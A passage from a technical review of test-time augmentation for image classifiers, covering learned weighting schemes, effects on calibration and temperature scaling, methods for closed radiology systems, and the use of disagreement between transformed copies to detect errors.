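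The split matters more for the Flowers-102 results. The networks learned their final layer from the official training set, which has only 1,020 images. ClassTTA learned from roughly 2,400 labelled images out of the test set's 6,000 or so, more than twice as many as the classifier itself. MobileNetV2's gain of 2.15 points over the plain mean may largely come from this extra labelled data.

Someone with 2,400 more labelled flower images could instead use them to train the classifier. In the first version of the paper, Shanmugam and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the original flower images plus growing shares of about 3,000 others. Once the training set was 60% to 70% larger, plain averaging added almost nothing. This result qualifies the correlation reported earlier, in which datasets with more examples per class gained more from averaging. The flower experiment is better evidence on this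 question because only the amount of data changed.

Part of ClassTTA's gain may not come from the transformations. Even with a single copy of the image, its weights would multiply each class's logit by a separate number, which could help a class that the network predicts too rarely. Fitting these numbers to the original image alone would show how much this contributes, but none of the paper's baselines does so.

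When Yang and colleagues used the official splits of Flowers-102, ClassTTA's advantage disappeared. With 30 copies it was less accurate than AugTTA on all four networks, and with 150 its accuracy on MobileNetV2 fell to 85.54%. They used a somewhat different policy, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the largest reported benefit of learned weights seems to depend on having an unusually large number of labels.

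### Bayesian weights and other recent methods

Kimura and Bondell's variational method treats the transformations as parts of a mixture. Each transformation yields a predicted distribution over labels, and its weight is the probability that an observed label came from that distribution. Fitting the weights to make the observed labels as likely as possible pushes the weights of unhelpful transformations towards zero. The method is meant for data with conflicting labels, such as a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people labelled every image.

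*BayTTA* (Sherkatghanad, Abdar and colleagues, 2024) does not rely on a single selection of copies. The method handles two classes, such as benign and malignant. It uses the predictions on the original image and its altered copies as inputs to a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a coefficient and converts the sum into a probability. Each non-empty subset of the inputs defines a separate regression, so the original and six rotated copies give 127 possible regressions.

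The method scores each regression with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra inputs:

$$\mathrm{BIC}_I = p_I \ln N - 2 \ln \tilde L_I, \qquad \text{weight}_I \propto e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_I/2}$$

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *N* the number of labelled images and *L̃* the regression's highest attainable likelihood. With 660 images, adding one more copy raises the penalty by ln 660, or about 6.5, so the copy has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 3.2 to be worth including. BayTTA then uses these weights to average the coefficients over the regressions. To save time, it starts with single inputs and keeps a regression only if its likelihood score exceeds the best so far.

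Sherkatghanad and colleagues compared BayTTA with plain averaging on five networks and three sets of medical images. It was more accurate in 13 of the 15 cases, by 0.57 points on average:

| Dataset | Test images | Average change from plain mean (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 660 | +0.53 | +0.13 to +1.05 |
| Breast ultrasound | 900 | +0.08 | −0.46 to +0.52 |
| Chest X-rays | 624 | +1.09 | +0.28 to +1.78 |

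These differences amount to a few images. The chest X-ray results, which look best, also come from very weak classifiers. Of the 624 test X-rays, 390 show pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would score 62.5%. MobileNetV2 scored 61.32% with plain averaging and 62.50% with BayTTA.

BayTTA was more useful as protection against a harmful augmentation policy. For a stronger network on the same X-rays, averaging predictions over the original and ten rotated copies lowered accuracy from 87.76% to 83.71%. BayTTA restored it to 87.76%, the same accuracy as using the original images alone.

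It is also unclear which labels the regressions used. The published algorithm takes a test image as input and uses labels to fit the coefficients, but does not specify a separate set of images for fitting. If Sherkatghanad and colleagues fitted the coefficients on the test images, this gave BayTTA an advantage over the plain mean, which has no coefficients to fit. Anyone applying the method should fit it on images kept out of the final test.

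Newer studies have mostly used learned weights for purposes other than accuracy. Le and colleagues fitted several weighting schemes on about 2,000 labelled CT scans per task. Calibration improved, but the classifiers did not get better at separating patients with a disease from those without it. For blood clots in the lungs, AugTTA lowered the AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it) from 0.651 to 0.635. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) concerns lists of possible answers instead of single ones. In that study, learned weights beat the plain average under one scoring rule but had no significant advantage under another.

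### Fewer copies for similar accuracy

Learning the weights can reduce computation more than it improves accuracy. A transformation with a weight of zero does not affect the prediction, so it can be skipped. With ResNet-50 and the expanded policy, AugTTA kept 37 of the 128 transformations on ImageNet and 20 on Flowers-102. Skipping the rest leaves the predictions unchanged and reduces the number of passes per image from 128 to 37 on ImageNet and 20 on Flowers-102.

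Greedy selection can go further. Shanmugam and colleagues included it in their comparison but limited it to three copies, citing the original experiments. This seems to be a misreading, because Molchanov and colleagues used up to three transformations in each sub-policy and between 5 and 100 sub-policies in each policy. Le and colleagues set the same limit of three. Their comparisons therefore say little about how accurate greedy search can be, but those of Shanmugam and colleagues show how far three copies can go:

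| ImageNet network | One pass | Mean of 30 standard copies | Best 3 standard copies | Best 3 expanded copies | Learned weights, 128 expanded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.38% | 72.69% | 72.50% | 72.49% | 72.57% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.66% | 72.45% | 71.57% | 71.05% | 71.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.37% | 71.02% | 70.80% | 70.91% | 70.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.78% | 76.91% | 76.73% | 76.12% | 76.36% |

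On every network except Inception-v3, three well-chosen standard copies gave accuracy within about 0.2 points of using all 30. But on Flowers-102, the three selected copies lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy from 90.28% to 88.28%, so the selected policy still needs testing on images that the search did not use.

In the larger search by Molchanov and colleagues, ten learned copies matched or slightly beat 20 random ones on ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2, and fell 0.1 points short on B5. The ImageNet search took 25 million passes, so saving ten passes per image would offset it after 2.5 million images. Searching with 5,000 validation images instead of 25,000 would lower that to 500,000 images, and reusing a policy from another network on the same dataset requires no new search.

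## Effects on calibration

Averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image usually makes a classifier less confident, which improves calibration only if the classifier was overconfident. The mixed expected calibration error (ECE) results in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* fit this pattern.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Whichever class wins the average, no copy gives that class more than the copy's own top probability. The confidence of the averaged prediction therefore cannot exceed the average confidence of the copies:

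$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_{m,k}$$

An example with two copies and two classes:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average of the two confidences | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies agree | cat, 0.90 | cat, 0.70 | 0.80 | cat, 0.80 |
| Copies disagree | cat, 0.90 | dog, 0.70 | 0.80 | cat, 0.60 |

When the classifier ranks the same class first for every augmented copy of an image, the averaged prediction is as confident as the individual predictions are on average. When the top class differs between copies, the averaged prediction is less confident than that.

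Like the convexity argument, this compares the average with a typical copy, not with the original image. In the cat-or-dog example from the first section, the three confidences were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55. The averaged prediction had a confidence of 0.53, which is below the copies' mean of 0.55 but above the original's 0.50. Averaging lowers confidence below that of a single ordinary pass only if the network was fairly sure of the original, as an accurate classifier usually is.

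The inequality also applies only to averages of probabilities. If two copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, averaging the logits gives 0.79, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.75. When the copies disagree, as in the second row of the table, averaging logits gives 0.66 instead of 0.60. Logit averaging therefore tends to preserve more of the network's confidence.

### Overconfident and well-calibrated networks

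Averaging tends to change accuracy as well as confidence. Suppose it lowers a network's mean confidence by four points and raises its accuracy by one. A network with a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 80% moves to 84% and 81%, so its overconfidence shrinks from eight points to three. If confidence and accuracy both start at 80%, they move to 76% and 81%, which makes the network underconfident by five points.

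The clearest demonstration comes from ensembles of separate networks. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged their predictions, once as trained and once after calibrating each network with its own temperature:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
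| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |
| Average first, then calibrate | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.303 |

Averaging reduced the calibration error of the overconfident networks but made it six times as large for the calibrated ones. More than half of the resulting underconfidence arose because accuracy rose by 7.6 points without a matching rise in confidence. The Brier score still improved, from 0.396 to 0.331, so the averaged predictions were better overall despite their poor calibration.

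Predictions for transformed copies of one image differ less than predictions from separate networks, so averaging them should have a smaller effect. The effect does not disappear when all the predictions come from one set of trained weights. Rahaman and Thiery also averaged the predictions of networks with randomly deactivated units, which raised expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.049 to 0.091. They had trained those networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident before any averaging.

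### Refitting the temperature

Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Applied to an averaged prediction, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes the prediction more confident. At T = 0.5, for example, an averaged prediction of 0.60 for cat and 0.40 for dog becomes 0.69 and 0.31.

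Augmentation raised the accuracy of deep ensembles on ImageNet but lowered their log-likelihood, except when the ensembles with and without augmentation were each set to their best temperature. Deep ensembles are close to their best temperature without any correction, and augmentation moved them away from it. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to the severity of the random crops. A crop that shows only a patch of grass or sky gives the network little basis for a confident prediction. Milder crops removed the problem.

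Milder crops are not always the better choice, though. Ashukha and colleagues note that severe crops can give much better final results if the user is willing to refit the temperature. The size of the ensemble matters too. These are the calibrated log-likelihoods:

| Networks in the ensemble | Centre crop | One random crop per network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.823 | −0.855 |
| 10 | −0.805 | −0.793 |
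| 50 | −0.788 | −0.739 |

With five networks, severe crops did harm that no temperature could repair. With ten or more they helped.

The best temperature also depends on the number of copies. Molchanov and colleagues found that it fell as they added copies, on every network they tested. This is expected in theory because the top probability is a convex function of the prediction. Mattei and Garreau's argument about convex losses therefore applies to it, and the expected confidence cannot rise as the number of random copies grows. Accuracy tends to improve, so the average becomes less confident relative to its accuracy and needs a lower temperature. In Molchanov and colleagues' experiments, stronger transformations also widened the gap between raw and calibrated log-likelihood.

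A temperature fitted to single passes is wrong for an average of 20 copies, and one fitted to 20 copies is wrong for five, so users need to refit it whenever they change the policy or the number of copies. Refitting takes little compute once they have stored the network's predictions for every copy of the validation images, because they can fit a temperature for 5, 10 or 20 copies without running the network again. Molchanov and colleagues found that the best temperature varied very little between samples of images, and that values fitted on validation images closely matched those fitted on test images.

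### Whether to average or calibrate first

The last two rows of the CIFAR-100 table differ only in the order of calibration and averaging. Calibrating each network before averaging gave an ECE of 0.132, compared with 0.034 for calibrating after averaging. Averaging lowers confidence, and calibrating first leaves this uncorrected. Rahaman and Thiery also tried a third procedure, in which all the networks share one temperature, chosen so that their average is well calibrated. This makes the individual networks slightly overconfident, which offsets the confidence lost in averaging. The third procedure worked about as well as calibrating last, but calibrating last is simpler.

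With transformed copies, the equivalent mistake is to fit a temperature on ordinary validation images, apply it to each copy, and average the results. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, tested a procedure that partly avoids it. They fitted a calibration method on unaltered images, averaged the logits of each test image and four mildly altered copies, and applied the calibration to the average. They did this with nine convolutional networks and four calibration methods. These are the mean results for temperature scaling, without and with the four copies:

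| Images | ECE, original only | ECE, with copies | Brier score, original only | Brier score, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.226 | 0.215 |
| Skin lesions | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.212 | 0.193 |

Test-time augmentation improved the Brier score and log-likelihood in all 12 combinations of the three datasets and four calibration methods. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved in six combinations and worsened in the other six, which included all four on the skin images. Accuracy on those images rose by 1.8 points, so part of the Brier score improvement there comes from more correct answers.

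Reusing the temperature fitted before averaging did little harm to calibration here, probably because the experiment used only a few mildly augmented copies and averaged logits, which preserves more confidence than averaging probabilities. The experiment did not test refitting the temperature after averaging, so its results don't show how much that would have helped.

The same team tested whether calibrated confidence could help decide which cases to send to a dermatologist. They took a ResNet-34 trained to tell melanoma from benign moles in pictures from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, and applied it to 830 pictures from a New York hospital. Without calibration, the network was at least 95% confident on 666 of them but correct on only 74% of those. Temperature scaling left 540 pictures above an 80% confidence threshold, with an accuracy of 75.2%. Adding the four copies also left 540 above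 the threshold, but with an accuracy of 78.7%.

That is about 19 more correct answers, and the starting point was poor. Benign moles made up 614 of the 830 pictures, so a program that always answered "benign" would be right 74% of the time.

### Keeping the original answer

Plain averaging changes some correct predictions into wrong ones, which may be unacceptable to someone who only wants better probabilities. Conde and Premebida (2022), in *Adaptive-TTA*, proposed a way to use the copies without ever changing the predicted class. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, developed it into two methods, V-ATTA and M-ATTA. Both blend the original prediction *p*₀ with a combined prediction *p̂* from the altered copies:

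$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\omega)\,p_0(x) + \omega\,\hat p(x)$$

The method learns an upper limit for ω from labelled validation images. For each test image, it starts at this limit and lowers ω in steps of 0.01 until the blend predicts the same class as the original.

In the cat-or-dog example, the original photograph scores 0.45 for cat and 0.50 for dog, while the mirror image and the crop average 0.575 for cat and 0.375 for dog. At ω = 0.20, cat and dog tie at 0.475. If the learned limit is 0.80, the method reduces ω to 0.19, and the prediction stays "dog" with a confidence of just under 0.48. If the animal is a cat, the prediction is still wrong, but its confidence is slightly lower than the original 0.50.

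V-ATTA computes *p̂* by averaging the logits of the copies made with each type of transformation, multiplying each average by a learned weight for that type, summing the results and applying a softmax. M-ATTA learns a separate weight for each combination of transformation type and class. As in AugTTA, the weights also adjust overall confidence.

Conde and colleagues tested both methods with a ResNet-50 on the two CIFAR datasets and on AID, a set of aerial photographs, using 1,000 validation images each time. They did not divide their Brier scores by the number of classes.

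| | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 Brier | AID ECE | AID Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.037 | 0.093 | 0.133 | 0.406 | 0.031 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.012 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.377 | 0.030 | 0.107 |
| V-ATTA | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.019 | 0.358 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| M-ATTA | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.373 | 0.023 | 0.063 |

On the CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling achieved nearly all of the reduction in ECE with only one pass per image. The Brier scores are stronger evidence that the augmented copies help. All four rows have the same accuracy because none of the methods changes the predicted class, so the lower Brier scores cannot come from extra correct answers. The copies must have helped the method separate safer predictions from riskier ones. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it uses only the original logits.

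The comparison does not include a plain average followed by temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether this much simpler procedure would have done as well as the learned weights and the fixed class.

M-ATTA also shows signs of overfitting. On CIFAR-100, its Brier score for the top class alone rose from 0.107 on the validation images to 0.135 on the test images, while V-ATTA's rose only from 0.124 to 0.127. M-ATTA needed roughly 2,500 to 4,000 validation images to overtake V-ATTA on CIFAR-10, but 5,000 were not enough on CIFAR-100, where it has ten times as many weights to learn.

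### Closed radiology systems

Hospitals that buy a closed AI system cannot retrain it or change its layers, but they can give it altered scans. Le and colleagues tested whether this alone improves the system's probabilities. They made 18 altered copies of each scan, using six types of alteration at three strengths. They tested one classifier for detecting blood clots in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) and another for detecting bleeding in the skull.

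Their own method, DualTTA, combines AugTTA's separate weight for each copy with V-ATTA's blend. It takes a weighted mean of the probabilities for the 18 copies,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{18}\theta_m\, p_m(x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{18}\theta_m}, \qquad \theta_m \ge 0$$

and blends it with the original prediction using the same formula as V-ATTA. The difference is in how it sets ω for each scan:

$$\omega(x) = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if } \max_c \hat p_c(x) - \max_c p_{0,c}(x) > 0.10 \\ \omega_{\text{pres}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

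Here ω is the learned limit, and ω_pres is the largest value up to ω that preserves the original class. The predicted class can therefore change only when the combined prediction for the augmented copies is clearly more confident than the prediction for the original image.

Suppose the original scan gives "no clot" a probability of 0.55 and the learned ω is 0.80. If the copies give "clot" 0.70, the difference in confidence is 0.15, so the method uses the full ω and the answer becomes "clot" at 0.65. If the copies give "clot" 0.62, the difference is only 0.07, so the method lowers ω to about 0.29 and the answer remains "no clot" at barely above 0.50.

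This rule cannot correct the most confident errors, although Le and colleagues say that it corrects overconfident ones. It requires the copies' confidence to exceed the original's by more than 0.10, which is impossible when the original confidence is 0.90 or higher, because no probability exceeds 1. A wrong answer at 0.95 therefore stays in place whatever the copies predict, although the blend may make it less confident.

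These are the means over three networks per task:

| Method | Clots, ECE | Clots, Brier | Bleeding, ECE | Bleeding, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble of the three networks | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Equal weights | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| Maximum over copies | 0.336 | 0.293 | 0.229 | 0.180 |
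| AugTTA | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| V-ATTA | 0.129 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

Averaging predictions across the augmented copies with equal weights greatly improved the poorly calibrated clot detector but did not help the bleeding detector, which was already fairly well calibrated. Taking each class's highest probability across the copies made both detectors' calibration much worse. This rule has the opposite effect to averaging because one very confident copy is enough to determine the result.

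DualTTA had the lowest ECE on both tasks, but its lead over V-ATTA was smaller than the variation among the three networks. On the bleeding task, it also had nearly the same ECE as temperature scaling, which needs one pass per scan instead of 19.

DualTTA made the clot detector's probabilities much better, but by Brier score they were still no more useful than the average risk. The detector was weak, with an AUC of 0.651, and 24% of the scans showed a clot. Reporting a 24% risk for every patient, without using the scan, would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.182, compared with 0.185 for DualTTA.

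Learned weights did not improve AUC for clots. For bleeding, AUC stayed between about 0.94 and 0.96 with every method.

Temperature scaling may have failed on the clot task because its single parameter can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5, so it cannot correct a detector that overestimates the risk for nearly everyone. Platt scaling, an older method, can correct this because it also adds an offset. Le and colleagues did not include it, and they class temperature scaling as a method that needs access to the model's internals. However, a user can recover a usable logit from a probability p as ln(p/(1 − p)). A hospital with the labelled scans that DualTTA requires could therefore fit either correction to the system's ordinary output, and should try that before running 18 extra passes.

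The team also simulated the closed systems by fine-tuning an existing CT model for each task, freezing it, and using only its output probabilities. A commercial product may preprocess scans in ways that undo some alterations, or return only a yes or no. For systems that return only a label, *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries* (2024) reports better calibration from repeated queries, but its baseline is easy to beat because it treats every answer as 100% certain.

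### Networks that are already underconfident

Much of the case for averaging as a calibration method assumes that networks are overconfident, as the ResNets of the 2010s typically were. But Minderer et al. (2021) found that vision transformers and other strong models of the time were better calibrated than earlier networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet.

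ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). For an underconfident model like ConvNeXt, lowering confidence and raising accuracy both worsen calibration. DualTTA would not solve this, because it only takes weighted averages of probabilities, which can never be more confident than the prediction for the most confident copy.

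Temperature scaling alone reduced the expected calibration error of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016, and that of the vision transformer from 0.038 to 0.021. None of these experiments averaged predictions over transformed copies, so the size of test-time augmentation's effect on the calibration of newer models is unknown. But ConvNeXt also gained almost no accuracy from augmentation in the StableTTA experiments, so there is little reason to run extra copies of each image through it to improve either accuracy or calibration.

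Underconfidence on ImageNet may not carry over to other images. On four medical datasets, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new. A user has to check whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on their own validation images before deciding how to correct it.

A fitted temperature also becomes unreliable when the images change. On the two most severe levels of ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no calibration. The temperature had been chosen to correct underconfidence on clean images, so it increased EVA's confidence when the damage had already made the model more confident relative to its accuracy. Using augmented copies does not remove this problem. When Conde and colleagues fitted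 their methods on AID and tested them on another collection of aerial photographs, ECE was 0.306 without calibration, 0.200 with temperature scaling and 0.190 with V-ATTA, many times higher than on AID itself.

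## Disagreement between copies as a sign of a wrong prediction

If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and its mirror image "cat", at least one label is wrong, so disagreement between transformed copies might help a user find errors. On ordinary images, disagreement is a less reliable sign of error than low confidence in a single pass, and checking for it takes several times as much computation. It is more useful when noise or a deliberate attack has made the confidence misleading.

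### Measuring disagreement

Suppose M copies, including the original, have predictions p₁ to p_M with mean p̄, and ŷ is the class predicted for the original. Three common scores are the variance V of that class's probability, the prediction entropy H of the mean, and the mutual information I:

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_{m,\hat y}-\bar p_{\hat y}\big)^2 \qquad I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

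A simpler score is the share of altered copies that keep the original label.

Photograph A in this table is the cat-or-dog example from the first section. For photograph B, the classifier is confident about every copy but predicts a different class for the crop, and the two remaining classes get 0.05 each.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | dog, 0.50 | dog, 0.90 |
| Mirror image | cat, 0.60 | dog, 0.90 |
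| Crop | cat, 0.55 | cat, 0.90 |
| Variance of "dog" | 0.004 | 0.161 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 | 0.42 |
| Altered copies that keep "dog" | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The entropy of the mean is nearly the same for both photographs because it rises both when the copies disagree and when the classifier is unsure about each copy. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty about the individual copies, leaving only the disagreement, and is about 50 times higher for B than for A. The label share instead ranks A as having more disagreement, because both altered copies of A received a different label from the original. However, the original prediction for A was so close to a tie that a small change was enough to switch the label.

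Researchers usually evaluate a disagreement score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct prediction as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of correct and wrong predictions gives 1. The obvious baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which needs only a single pass on the original image.

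### Early results

Ayhan and Berens (2018) used test-time augmentation to estimate the uncertainty of a classifier for photographs of the retina. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) tested disagreement as an error detector on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured how far the prediction for one altered copy diverged from that for the original. The AUROC was 0.809 with a mirror image and 0.708 with a grey-scale copy, compared with 0.807 for the maximum softmax probability.

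Training a small network to recognise errors from the logits worked better. It reached 0.813 with the original image's logits alone and 0.846 when the logits for five altered copies were added. The copies helped less on ImageNet. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.875 for the trained detector with copies. The 2018 paper reports 0.866 for the detector without copies, so about three quarters of the improvement came from using a trained detector on the original image's logits.

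By 2020, two members of the team had switched from measuring disagreement to averaging. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) score a prediction by the mean probability of its class over all the copies, which is 0.42 for photograph A and 0.62 for B. They rated each scoring method from 0 (the worst possible ranking of the predictions) to 100 (the best). Averaging added 1.1 to 1.4 points on ImageNet and 14.9 points on SVHN, a set of house-number digits on which the maximum softmax probability did unusually badly (69.0).

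For a user who can tolerate a 1% error rate, averaging raised the share of SVHN images that the classifier could handle alone from 17% to 56%. On ImageNet, the share rose by only 1.7 percentage points at the same error rate. The team used labelled images to choose a different set of transformations for each dataset. The choice matters because a mirrored digit is usually not a digit, and using the mirror image alone gave a score of 38.6 on SVHN.

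Blending the test image with other images is a more drastic way to provoke disagreement. In *Test-Time Mixup Augmentation for Data and Class-Specific Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) mix each skin-lesion picture with 30 training pictures from each of seven classes. They subtract the share of the training picture's known label from each of the 210 predictions, count the top remaining class as a vote, and compute the entropy of the votes. They report that this method separates right from wrong answers better than flips and rotations or randomly deactivated units. However, their skin-lesion test had only 193 pictures, and the network must be trained on blended images.

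### Models that return only a label

Some closed systems return a label without a probability, so the user has no confidence to compare with. *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries* estimates one from the share of altered copies, s, that keep the original label:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(s)}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* is a number fitted on labelled images. The formula assumes that the alterations add normally distributed noise to the network's internal representation of the image. The share of copies that stay on the same side of the boundary between two classes then shows how far the representation is from that boundary. With *a* = 1, a label that stays the same on 90% of copies gets a confidence of 0.78, and one that stays the same on half of them gets 0.50.

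The study compares this with assuming 100% confidence in every answer. These are its results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with two randomly rotated copies per image:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence | 85.3% | 0.147 | 0.295 | 0.500 |
| Two rotated copies | 84.3% | 0.128 | 0.290 | 0.608 |

The baseline is very weak. Its ECE is the error rate, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every prediction gets the same score. A user with the labelled images needed to fit *a* could instead measure the system's accuracy and report it as the confidence for every answer. A constant confidence of 0.853 would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.27, better than the rotated copies and without any extra queries.

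Repeated queries help show which answers are wrong, which a constant cannot do. With 50 rotated copies of each CIFAR-10 image, disagreement between copies identified a ResNet-50's wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.875. This is valuable when a system hides its probabilities.

### Comparison with ordinary confidence

When the classifier's probabilities are available, agreement between copies is useful only if it adds information beyond them. The broadest test of this is *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (Kalita and Singh, 2026), which reports 201 evaluations on small photographs, landscape scenes and retinal scans. Kalita and Singh altered each image in six mild ways: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression.

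Their consistency score combines label stability S, the share of the six copies that keep the original label, with D, the average change in the top probability:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

With the two altered copies in the example above, photograph A has S = 0 and D = 0.075, so C is 0.46. Photograph B has S = 0.5 and D = 0, so C is 0.75. The crop changed the answer for B from dog to cat, but D is still zero because the top probability was 0.90 both times. Kalita and Singh tried versions of D that avoid this flaw, but none did as well as ordinary confidence.

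These are the AUROCs for detecting errors on clean images:

| Models | Evaluations | Maximum softmax probability | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
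| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The frozen networks kept their ImageNet weights and received a new final layer for each dataset. The deficit for the frozen convolutional networks was 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. Computing the score requires seven passes per image, and on a laptop graphics processor it took 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass.

Agreement was least useful for detecting high-confidence errors, which users most need help with. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than guessing. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six alterations on the CIFAR-10 networks, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

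Averaging again did better than measuring disagreement. On the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mean confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single pass. On the mixed set, mean confidence and the single pass both had an AUROC of 0.865, while label agreement between the same kinds of copies had 0.742.

### Why label changes add so little

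Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality that holds for any classifier. The logit margin γ is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. The displacement Δ lists how much each logit changes when the image is altered, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A label can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The proof takes four steps:

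1. Suppose the original label is "dog" and the altered copy's label is "cat". On the original, dog leads cat by at least γ.
2. For cat to catch up, its logit has to gain at least γ on dog's, so Δ_cat − Δ_dog ≥ γ.
3. Let *a* and *b* be the sizes of these two changes, ignoring their signs. Then a + b ≥ γ.
4. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). The sum a² + b² is at most ‖Δ‖², because Δ may include changes to other classes too. So γ ≤ a + b ≤ √2‖Δ‖.

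With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1, so the displacement must be at least 0.71 long. Lowering the top logit by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 makes the two classes tie with a displacement of exactly that length, so the factor √2 cannot be smaller.

The ordinary pass already gives the margin, so running the copies adds information about errors only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same original logits. The inequality doesn't show whether they do. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting images into ten groups by margin and checking whether displacement separated wrong predictions from right ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The images whose labels changed were mostly those with small margins, which a user could have found without the copies.

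This is strong evidence about mild alterations and label changes, but copies did help the trained detector on STL-10, which gained 0.033 from them. That detector used flips as well as colour and contrast changes, and it received the logits for every copy instead of a count of changed labels. The classifier was also weak, at about 70% accuracy, which left more room for improvement.

### Noise and attacks

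The argument fails when something has distorted the original logits. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all 19, the consistency score was slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability (0.828 against 0.835). But on the four kinds of noise, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Noise had made the networks badly overconfident, with average confidence 38 points above accuracy.

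Most of the useful information came from the blurred copy, which alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise.

It is hard to exploit this without knowing what is wrong with the images. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence and tested it on noisy images:

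| Labelled images used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC from consistency |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
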